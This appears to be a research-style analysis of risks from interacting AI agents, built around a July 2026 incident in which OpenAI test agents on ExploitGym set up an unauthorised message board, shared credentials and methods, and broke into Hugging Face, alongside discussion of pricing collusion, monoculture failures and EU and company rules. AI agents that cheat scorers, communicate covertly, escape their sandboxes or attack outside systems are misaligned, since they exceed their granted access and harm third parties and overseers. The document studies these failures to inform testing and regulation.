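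The model and the group are also hard to separate because the research model was in training in May and June, when agents were already using an earlier message board. A habit that each copy brought to the July test may therefore have begun in interactions among agents before training built it into the model.

### What the test and the shared service contributed

Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for other ways to succeed. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a task they had solved.

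Some of the 198 may be solvable. ExploitGym estimates that the intended flaw is useless in about 30% to 40% of the target programs, which is more than the share of tasks that OpenAI's models failed to solve. Both figures could be right if agents found the flag in some of these programs by another route, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got it.

The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to explore its surroundings and find the board. This makes the effect of impossible tasks harder to isolate, because an agent that can't solve its task also works longer. A fair comparison would give agents with solvable and unsolvable tasks the same amount of time.

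Running so many agents at once also made it likely that at least one would find an opening. If each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding one alone, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% with ten agents and 70% with 1,200. This effect requires no cooperation, and at that rate 1,200 isolated agents would produce about one breach on average. The shared service let the other agents use the opening once one had found it.

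After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym if it ran with the instructions and software that customers' models use, and reports that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that the test conditions mattered, though the experiments are preliminary and changed the instructions and the software together. The lower rate can still be too high for a large population. If it fell from 1% to 0.01% per agent, the chance of at least one breach among 20,000 agents would be 86%.

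OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: cheating to earn rewards, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. The technical report calls the result "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The list is a reasonable account of the causes, but the claim of rarity is less convincing. Agents improvised a board in May, were still using one in late June, and started at least two more on 8 July.

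### Runs that would separate the causes

Investigators should test each suspected cause with a run that changes only that factor. The runs should use simulated targets so that a successful attack harms nobody.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange between agents | Give each agent its own copy of the shared service | Agents reach fewer milestones, and breaches stay separate | Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model |
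| Each copy's reaction to the news | Show a lone agent a recording of the board | It joins as readily as the agents did in July | Not possible without the research model |
| Influence of a particular message | Restart a hesitant agent just before the message and leave it out | It continues less often | Not possible without the research model |
| Habits from training | Train a similar model without rewards for improvised communication | Few agents start or use a board | OpenAI's monitoring found that serious cases rose during training, but the cause was outside the investigators' scope |
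| Impossible tasks | Use only tasks with known solutions | The board stays small or never forms | Unsolved tasks dominated the discussions |
| Number of agents | Run isolated groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 | More agents produce more breaches without any exchange | No such comparison appears in the investigators' report |
| Weak instructions and controls | Use the setup that customers' models have | Breaches become rarer | OpenAI reports a drop of more than a hundredfold |

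The recording of the board serves the same purpose as the recorded rival in a pricing experiment. If a lone agent joins just as readily when nobody can reply, live discussion isn't needed to explain why the agents joined. The group would still matter because the credentials and methods in the recording came from it.

To measure what the exchange added, an investigator needs the same two baselines as for any team of agents: one agent with the whole group's computing budget, and 1,200 agents with no connection to each other.

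Changing one condition at a time can make each one seem responsible for nearly all the attacks. Suppose that 60% of agents attack an outside system when they share a board and have impossible tasks. With impossible tasks but no board, 2% attack. With a board but solvable tasks, 3% do, and with neither condition, none do. Removing the board therefore prevents 97% of the attacks, and removing the impossible tasks prevents 95%. These shares can't be added because most attacks require both conditions. Together, the conditions raise the attack rate by 60 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 55 percentage points beyond the sum of their separate effects.

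An investigator should therefore test the conditions in combination and repeat each combination with several separate groups. The July incident is one run of one combination, regardless of how many agents took part.

OpenAI may be able to learn more without switching the research model back on. Several agents often had the same task, and some of these duplicates may never have found the board. OpenAI could compare duplicates that had the same model and a similar budget, and check whether those that never found the board broke into anything. Wijk and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because OpenAI had selected the transcripts for signs of intrusion or contact with the board. The comparison would still be imperfect, because an agent that finds the board may be more inclined to explore than its duplicate.

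On the evidence so far, the exchange of discoveries best explains the scale and speed of the attack. It explains less well why agents tried to break out at all, because single agents did so in training and had strong reasons to try in this test. The model's persistence and readiness to collaborate probably made the exchange far more dangerous than it would have been among other agents. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the cause was not mainly structural, because OpenAI controlled the model, the tasks and the shared service and could have prevented the attack on its own.

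### Mistaken causes

Many of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment, more than a day before Hugging Face locked the agents out. They included all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these runs. An investigator who overlooked this earlier stop could easily credit Hugging Face's defences with the whole fall in activity. Investigators also can't tell from the stop how much the attack depended on its coordinators, because many ordinary agents stopped with them.

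An early mistake by the investigators made the group look more organised than it was. They took "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in a collective plan. The word was part of two agents' names and came from the program in their task. The investigators discovered this only on their third visit, when they had enough transcripts to match messages to the agents that wrote them.

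The agents also misread ordinary technical events. When some of their sandboxes reset without warning, agents on the board first blamed memory errors, but others then reported resets when they had plenty of free memory. One agent inferred from very few cases that the resets followed a regular schedule. It told the others to prepare for another wave of resets, which did not come when it predicted. Anyone who read only its message could have thought the agent knew of a plan, when it was guessing about a fault.

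OpenAI's response to the earlier board shows the harm a partial diagnosis can do. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert linked it to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Heavy use by agents brought the service down on 4 July, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They blocked the known security flaw, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. But the leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand the importance of the agents' communication.

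The repair served as an accidental experiment because it removed the old messages and the known flaw but left agents with impossible tasks and a service they could all reach. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again by the following afternoon.

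## Weighing the two as sources of structural and systemic risk

OpenAI's repair in early July changed neither the model nor the conditions that led agents to cooperate. Someone with a limited budget for safety has to choose which of these to work on first. Five criteria help to compare the risk from a single model's abilities with the risk from interaction:

- Warning: can a test or an early sign reveal the danger before the harm occurs?
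- Speed: does the harm spread faster than people can respond?
- Reversibility: can people undo the harm afterwards?
- Responsibility: could an identifiable person or company have prevented the harm, and do they have to answer for it?
- Safe models: would the harm still occur if every model, tested alone, did what its owner wanted?

These criteria describe how a harm would unfold but not how likely it is, which nobody can yet estimate for most of these risks.

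### Safe models that do harm together

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make the most detailed case for interaction as a source of risk. They distinguish three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

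To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers gave two copies of GPT-3.5 extra training in how to make way for an ambulance. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other learned the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. In 40 simulated encounters on a two-lane road, the pair blocked the ambulance 31 times. Copies without the extra training blocked it only twice. Each specialised model followed its own rule correctly, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

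Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at predicting each other. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing a goal that clashes with the common interest. This is why they argue that aligning each agent with its owner is not enough. The five agents that overloaded a shared server in Huang and colleagues' experiment did what their payoffs rewarded, and agents faithfully serving five rival companies might do the same.

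They also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures:

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents lack facts that others hold, so they bargain badly or deceive each other |
| Network effects | Errors spread along connections, and a small change in the connections alters the behaviour of the whole |
| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour agents with harmful habits |
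| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to each other and set off feedback loops, cycles or chaos |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make threats that nobody can withdraw |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers combine many agents, or one compromised agent compromises others |

Interaction can make harm irreversible through commitment. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer give orders. Such a threat deters an enemy best if nobody can cancel it, but that also prevents anyone from stopping a launch triggered by a false alarm.

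The evidence for the other factors varies in strength. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer factual questions from the latest version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step would produce this fall, and no single step would look alarming. But one copy rewriting its own text eight times would presumably do just as badly, so this is evidence of compounding errors more than of a group effect.

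Some harms do occur only in groups of agents. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Gu and others on simulated networks of up to a million agents that can read images. A single doctored image, passed from agent to agent, could compromise the entire network in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, compromising a thousand agents takes 10 steps and compromising a million takes 20. Testing one copy of the model on the image would reveal the weakness, but not how fast the image would spread through a network.

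Hammond and colleagues deliberately left out any risk that a single system would pose in much the same way, so the length of their list is not evidence that interaction is the greater danger. They wrote in early 2025 that most of these risks had not yet appeared, and they knew of no case in which advanced agents had formed a collective that posed an obvious risk. The attack on Hugging Face may now be such a case, though most of its participants seem to have joined to further their own tasks.

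In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) try to define the risks that only interaction can produce. They call a risk emergent and systemic if tests of single models can't reveal it, it arises from the structure of the interaction, and it makes the whole system less safe, reliable or accountable. Whether a risk meets the first condition depends on how thorough the tests are. In the naming experiment by Ashery and colleagues, for example, single agents seemed to lack the group's preference for the letter M, but only because the test gave them no history.

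Bisconti and colleagues also list sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, among the risks. Testers can find sycophancy in a single model, so it fails the first condition. Bisconti and colleagues call their scheme preliminary and have not yet tested it experimentally.

### General intelligence from a network of agents

AI systems might also become much more capable by interacting with each other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent.

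Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of agents producing a financial report. One agent assigns the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends, after which the first writes the summary. They conclude that the group has an ability that none of its members has. This is true only because the designer gave each member different tools, and a single agent with all the tools might do as well. In Kim and colleagues' tests on financial analysis, most of the gain from using teams didn't require the members to communicate.

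Single models have also improved since Tomašev and colleagues cited evidence that most could not complete software tasks longer than three hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. As single models become more capable, general intelligence becomes less likely to appear first in a group of agents.

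The economic part of the argument is stronger. Using the best available model for every task is expensive, so companies have a reason to combine cheaper, specialised agents even if one agent could do everything. Standard protocols that let agents find and hire each other make this easier.

A patchwork would be hard to recognise. Tomašev and colleagues think it could form gradually, without a clear moment of arrival, or suddenly, if someone introduced a better program for dividing tasks among existing agents. In the sudden case, the network's abilities would jump without a new model, so a safety test triggered by a model release would miss the change. The researchers suggest watching for tasks that only groups of agents can solve and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

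### Dangerous groups need able members

The main argument for treating the ability of single models as the more basic danger is that a group can only combine what its members are able to do. The July agents would not have got into Hugging Face, however many messages they had exchanged, if none of them had been able to use leaked credentials or run code on a server.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, gives two reasons why developers should improve their models more slowly. First, he writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. His second reason is the July attack. He argues that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet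 with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In this argument, ability rises while the group and its aims stay fixed. That is a sensible case to consider, since ability is rising quickly. But one could also keep ability fixed and increase the number of agents or the connections between them, so the argument doesn't show that ability matters more.

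Amodei also describes the swarm as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective", which goes beyond the evidence about why agents joined the attack or sacrificed their own runs.

Amodei thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out cyberattacks. That supports the view that a dangerous swarm needs capable members, though some groups can be dangerous without them. The trading programs of 2010 had no general ability, but their owners had connected them to a market that many other people depended on. A simple program controlling part of a power grid could also do great harm.

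The growth of ability also has a structural cause in competition between developers. A developer that fears being overtaken has a reason to hurry even if it would prefer that everyone slowed down. Of the three steps Amodei proposes, a company can take only the first alone, which is to admit outside evaluators. The others require coordination among companies and then among governments. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he also wants democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible, so that they have room to slow down.

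### Whether many copies are one agent

One could object that a thousand agents running the same model are really one agent acting in a thousand places, so the distinction between a single model and a population disappears. Amodei's earlier image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" can be read this way. Quartz summarises it as millions of systems coordinating flawlessly at machine speed. Tomašev and colleagues also count shared origins as an advantage, because copies of one model are less likely to have conflicting aims.

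The objection is right about some populations. If copies receive the same input, don't influence each other and nearly always respond the same way, testing one copy predicts what all of them will do. The developer can also correct all of them by changing one model. The July agents' habit of starting message boards may partly be such a case.

It fails when copies have different information. In July, for example, agents learned about the scorer from copies that had already finished. A single copy's behavior without messages to read would not have been enough to predict this.

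Copies can also have different interests. One copy of a model may bargain for a buyer while another bargains for the seller. Keppo and colleagues' two pricing agents ran the same model, and they charged more when told to value future profits. Treating them as one agent would not explain the higher prices, which depended on what each seller could expect from the other.

Ownership also affects the risk. OpenAI could have stopped all the July agents, whether one counts them as one agent or 1,200. If 1,200 companies each ran a copy, the same behaviour would involve 1,200 owners, most of whom would know nothing about the others.

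The objection therefore applies to a special case, which an evaluator can check for by giving one copy the whole group's information and computing budget. If that copy does everything the group did, the group is one agent for practical purposes. The number of copies is then better treated as part of the model's ability, which a test of a single copy on a small budget would underestimate.

### The arithmetic of monoculture

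A population of identical agents can be more dangerous than a mixed one even if its members never communicate. Suppose 1,000 agents each make a mistake on 1% of inputs, and all receive the same input. If their mistakes are independent, an average of 10 agents err on each input, with a standard deviation of about 3, and the chance that 50 or more err at once is less than one in a billion billion. If the agents are identical, the average is still 10, but all 1,000 err together on 1% of inputs and none err on the rest.

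You can't tell the two populations apart by measuring only the average error rate. If harm is proportional to the number of mistakes, both do the same harm on average. But many systems can withstand a few failures and break down when there are too many. If harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous mistakes, the identical population does about 90 times as much harm on average as the other.

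Replacing one model with several doesn't always help. The table adds a population of ten unrelated models, each used by 100 agents.

| 1,000 agents given the same input | Average number of errors | Chance of more than 50 errors | Chance of more than 150 errors | Chance that all err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 10 | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Ten unrelated models, 100 agents each | 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | Practically zero |
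| One model | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If the surrounding system breaks down after 50 errors, a breakdown is nearly ten times as likely with ten models as with one, because any one model's failure is enough to cause it. If the system can absorb 150 errors, a breakdown is less than half as likely with ten models as with one. A regulator who wants more variety should therefore first find out how many simultaneous errors the system can withstand.

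Real populations lie between these extremes. Language models choose their words partly at random, so copies don't always make the same mistake, while different models can share weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because only well-funded companies can afford to build the best ones. These models often learn from overlapping data, and sometimes from each other's output. Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. If the errors of each pair of agents have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation in the example rises from about 3 to about 32.

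The danger also depends on whether agents share inputs. Identical agents working on unrelated problems err at different times, much like independent ones. But a piece of market news reaches many agents at once, and an attacker can deliberately create a shared input by finding a message that misleads one copy and sending it to all of them.

Improving each model reduces this risk mostly by making failures rarer, not smaller. Halving the error rate to 0.5% halves the number of inputs on which the identical agents fail, but all 1,000 still fail together. Identical agents also have advantages. A single correction fixes all of them, and the two untrained copies in the driving experiment coordinated far better than the two specialists.

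### Slow change without a jump or a crash

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that systemic harm can be sudden or slow. A mistake in an electricity grid run by AI agents could cause a blackout within moments. Interactions between media, recommendation algorithms and public opinion can erode a society over years, and they give rising political polarisation as an example. Researchers still dispute how much algorithms contribute to that rise, but the distinction is useful because a circuit breaker or an emergency stop does nothing against gradual harm.

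Critch's influential *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes scenarios in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. Critch gives wars and economies as obvious examples.

In one story, companies automate their work and then their management. They increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. The web gradually uses up resources that people need and machines don't. Competitive pressure drives this process. If one company holds back, another takes its place, so replacing a reckless company with a careful one changes little.

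A company could use its resources against its own shareholders even if its AI serves them faithfully. All shareholders might prefer a slower and safer economy, but each might lose money if only their own company slowed down, so an AI serving them would face the same pressure not to slow down. Aligned AI could also help the owners negotiate binding limits, so the story depends on whether they can enforce an agreement. Critch's stories give researchers a reason to look for such processes, but they are not evidence that a fatal one exists. Researchers could test for one in a simulated economy by replacing some of the agents with more cautious ones and checking whether the outcome changes.

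*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. As AI systems take over more of the work, institutions have less reason to respond to people's needs. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies depends less on workers. Each step toward automation may make sense to whoever takes it. Losses in one area make losses in others harder to resist, because people with less economic power tend to have less political influence.

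*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe caused by a very powerful AI with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until a further shock brings it down. Suppose a society can at first absorb a shock of size 100, this capacity shrinks by 3% a year, and a shock of size 60 occurs every ten years. The society survives the first shock, when its capacity is about 74, but fails at the second, when its capacity is about 54. Someone investigating only the final event would blame the shock, although the society had survived an identical one ten years earlier.

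Neither account requires an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense, because steady improvement in AI would be enough. Both are closer to population-level emergence, if the population includes companies, governments and people as well as AI agents. They are also the hardest to test. People might notice their loss of influence and reverse it, as they have regulated other technologies, and neither argument can rule this out.

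### The comparison by criteria

| Criterion | One model's ability | Interaction among agents | Slow structural change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A developer can test before release but may miss an ability | Tests of single models often miss the problem, while tests of groups may reveal it | Signs may be visible for years, but people disagree about what they mean |
| Speed | Depends on how people or the model use the ability | Seconds or minutes in trading, days in the July attack, months or years in pricing | Years or decades |
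| Reversibility | A developer can restrict a model it hosts but can't recall one that others have downloaded | A pause can stop a crash, but it can't retrieve stolen data | Hard to reverse if people have lost the power to do so |
| Responsibility | Usually the developer, the user or both | Clear if one company runs all the agents, unclear if they have many owners | Spread across so many people that nobody can be singled out |
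| Would safe models prevent it? | Largely, if safety includes resisting misuse | Not always | Probably not by itself |

The law helps least with the criterion of responsibility. Hammond and colleagues point out that even when a single agent causes harm, a court may be unable to hold anyone liable if neither the developer nor the user should have expected it. With several agents, the court also has to divide the blame. Joint and several liability helps with this by letting a victim claim the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, but only after the court has established that someone is responsible.

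On the last criterion, interaction between agents seems to be the greater source of structural risk. If a harm comes from the incentives of many owners, making one of their models safer changes little, and making all of them safer may not be enough. A model's ability probably does more than interaction to determine how bad a deliberate attack can be. Systemic risk depends on both, because a failure must be serious enough to matter and must have a way to spread.

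### Where the two add, multiply or stand alone

The previous section used the example of an attack that requires three discoveries. The same calculation shows how ability and interaction combine. The table gives the chance that the attack succeeds, assuming the discoveries are independent.

| Each agent's chance of making each discovery | 1,200 isolated agents | 1,200 agents that share discoveries |
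|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | About one in a billion | 0.14% |
| 1% | 0.12% | More than 99.99% |
| 10% | 70% | Practically certain |

If the least able, isolated agents become a hundred times more able, their chance of success rises to only 0.12%. If they are instead allowed to share, it rises to only 0.14%. Making both changes makes success almost certain. Someone who had tested the more able agents in isolation and the less able agents together would have found little danger in either test.

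The table also shows that sharing matters most at intermediate levels of ability. The weakest agents usually fail even when they share, and the most capable often succeed without sharing. If models continue to improve, isolating agents from each other may therefore protect less than it would have in July 2026. The exact numbers mean little because real discoveries are not independent.

The two risks simply add up when they harm the same victim independently. A hospital might lose money because its suppliers' pricing agents keep prices high, and lose patient records because a single capable agent breaks into its computers. Preventing one harm would not reduce the other.

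Greater ability can also reduce the risk from interaction. Hammond and colleagues expect better models to coordinate more reliably when they share a goal. A more capable agent in the driving experiment might have worked out which country it was in or noticed what the other car was doing.

Interaction alone can cause systemic harm. In 2010, simple trading programs turned a large sale into a market-wide fall, which required no jump in any program's ability. A model's ability can also be enough by itself. For example, one person could use a single copy of a model to find a serious flaw in software that millions of people use. Isolating that copy from other agents would not prevent the harm, so protection has to come from the model, the developer's control over who uses it, or a quick repair of the software.

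## Choosing what to test, monitor and regulate

Most rules for advanced AI apply to one model at a time and depend on how capable the model is and what its developer did before releasing it. These rules suit dangers that come from a single model's abilities, but a group of agents can do harm even when every model in it has passed its tests.

### The EU's definition of systemic risk

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale to the businesses that build on a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In finance, by contrast, small institutions can pose a systemic risk if they get into financial trouble at the same time.

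The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the test for classifying a model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Commission can also designate a model with an equivalent impact, and it can change the threshold.

Whether a model crosses this threshold depends on the computation used to train it, regardless of how many copies are running. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 1,200 copies that each process 10 million tokens use about 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.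 Even if the law counted these operations, they would add less than 0.03% to the training total.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that even less advanced models may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or the software around them. The AI Act Service Desk adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards designating it as a systemic risk. It also says that the Act does not treat agents as a separate category and that the Commission's thinking about them is still preliminary.

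### What the Code of Practice asks

CSET lists four main duties for developers of models with systemic risk: to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the signatories, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign have to show in another way that they comply.

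Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and compares them with limits it set in advance. If the risks are unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Every signatory has to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Independent evaluators normally test the model too. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

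The Code lists a model's tendency to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems among the possible sources of these risks. It also requires evaluators to test a model with the tools and software that its users are likely to have. A developer whose customers run its model in teams therefore has a reason to test teams, although the Code's appendix on evaluations does not explicitly call for this.

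The law also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Most of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face ran such a model. The Code asks signatories to assess risks during development, but this probably helps only with models they intend to release.

### Capability thresholds set by companies

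OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to levels of ability. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as Critical if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The rating also applies if the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model at this level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model's release two days later, described stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Reaching the threshold therefore led to more safeguards but did not prevent release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may misclassify legitimate work as misuse and interrupt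 long tasks, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic also uses capability thresholds. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The thresholds are part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, so they hold only as long as Anthropic chooses to keep them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

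Thresholds of this kind can also miss a dangerous group, because a company could rate every model correctly and still underestimate what many copies can do together. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated High, one level below Critical, and Astra took no part in the attack.

### The comparison with banks

An essay in Social Europe compares the AI Act to financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, when supervisors examined banks one by one and neglected the financial system as a whole. Just as a solvent bank can add to financial instability, an agent that follows every rule can add to a dangerous collective pattern.

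The comparison with banks is good, but it doesn't show that examining single models is a mistake. After the crisis, supervisors still examined individual banks and added rules for the system as a whole. The essay also understates how far the EU rules already account for interaction.

The main argument for model-level rules is that a model has an identifiable maker who can test, delay or change it before release. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, cites the idea that developers have a "particular responsibility" because many other systems build on their models. Fixing a weakness in a model also protects every product that uses the corrected version. A market of agents has no single maker, and it doesn't exist until different owners release their agents into it.

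This defence works well for abilities and for habits that every copy shares, but badly for harms that depend on which agents meet and under what rules. For those harms, someone has to be responsible for the group, such as the company that runs all the agents or the exchange on which they trade.

### Trials of many agents before deployment

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations that control all the agents in a group to test in stages, so that early failures can do little harm. An organisation starts with simulations and gradually exposes the agents to more realistic conditions. It also compares the group with suitable baselines, studies records of its behaviour and deliberately tries to make it fail. The paper recommends gathering several kinds of evidence because no single test is reliable enough.

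Before running a trial, the organisation has to decide which interactions to include. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems designed Agentology, a set of diagrams, for this purpose. According to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, the diagrams trace how signals pass between agents, people and their surroundings, and where feedback could build up. The organisation can use them to help choose what to test, but not to estimate how often a failure will occur.

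Estimating that rate takes a lot of computing. To be 95% confident that a group fails in fewer than 1% of runs, an organisation needs 299 runs without a failure, because 0.99<sup>299</sup> is just under 5%. That requires 2,990 agents if each group has ten, or almost 359,000 if each has 1,200. Runs can also be long, as some of the July agents ran for days.

Small trials are cheaper but may miss a problem that appears only in large groups. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while 1,200 can form about 719,000. A reasonable compromise is to run many small groups and a few large ones, and check whether problems become more common as the groups grow.

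A trial can also leave out the condition that makes a group dangerous. A short trial with solvable tasks, for example, might not have revealed the behaviour seen in July. Testing pricing agents poses a different problem. The programs that Calvano and colleagues trained lost most of their extra profit when paired with new partners, so a regulator that tested one firm's program against a rival program the regulator supplied might see competitive prices that don't exist in the real market.

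### Shared channels, identities and different models

Separating agents limits how far discoveries can spread, but partial separation may help less than expected. Suppose again that an attack needs three discoveries and that each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1% chance of making each. The table shows how the risk changes with the size of the groups that can share discoveries.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one group succeeds |
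|---|---|
| All 1,200 agents share | More than 99.99% |
| 24 groups of 50 | 78% |
| 120 groups of 10 | 10% |
| No sharing | 0.12% |

Each of the 24 groups of 50 is still large enough to succeed often. Separation has little downside when agents can work independently, but more when they need each other's findings. It also fails if agents find an unintended communication channel, as they did in July.

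Identification would link actions to the agent that took them and to its owner. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises a proposal by Tomašev and colleagues for permanent digital identities and activity records that nobody can alter. Identification would mainly help after an incident, as account records did after the Flash Crash.

An agent's identity is useful only if it is hard to discard or steal. An owner could keep registering new agents, and an agent using someone else's credentials would leave a misleading record. Companies may also lack an authority they all trust to issue identities, and privacy law can limit how logs are shared.

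Using different models reduces the chance that all agents fail together. But each new model needs its own tests, and some may be worse or more expensive than the one they replace. Mixing models can make smaller failures more common, and it didn't reliably reduce collusion in Lee's pricing experiment. The protection can also fail unnoticed if models with different names learned from much the same data.

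### Reporting and investigating incidents

The Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, with deadlines that depend on the harm. The law firm BCLP mentions deadlines of two and five days for some kinds of harm, and the Code allows 15 days for serious harm to a person's health or to property. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

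The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be too late. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour in July before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. A reporting rule can't shorten that delay unless the company also monitors its agents.

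Reporting model by model can also miss large harms. If agents from ten companies each cause a small part of one, every company may conclude that it has nothing serious to report. The AI Office would need reports of smaller events too, and a way to connect them.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. By May 2026, it had documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Under its proposal, investigators could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They could also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether its behaviour changed. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts earlier.

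### Competition law and pricing software

Competition law is one of the few areas in which authorities already deal with interacting programs, but they usually have to prove that competitors made an agreement. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords to help them raise rents together. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement. RealPage would stop using competing landlords' current confidential data to set rents, train its models on their confidential data only if it was at least a year old, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

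States have also passed laws on pricing algorithms. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and forbids coercing a business into adopting the algorithm's price. New York passed a law in 2025 that bars landlords from using software that coordinates rents with data from several owners.

These measures suit cases in which competitors feed data into one company's product, but they fit tacit coordination less well. Calvano and colleagues' programs used only prices that every seller could see, so a ban on sharing confidential data would not have affected them. Two shops that use the same general-purpose language model are a harder case, because they share a supplier but may never have agreed to anything.

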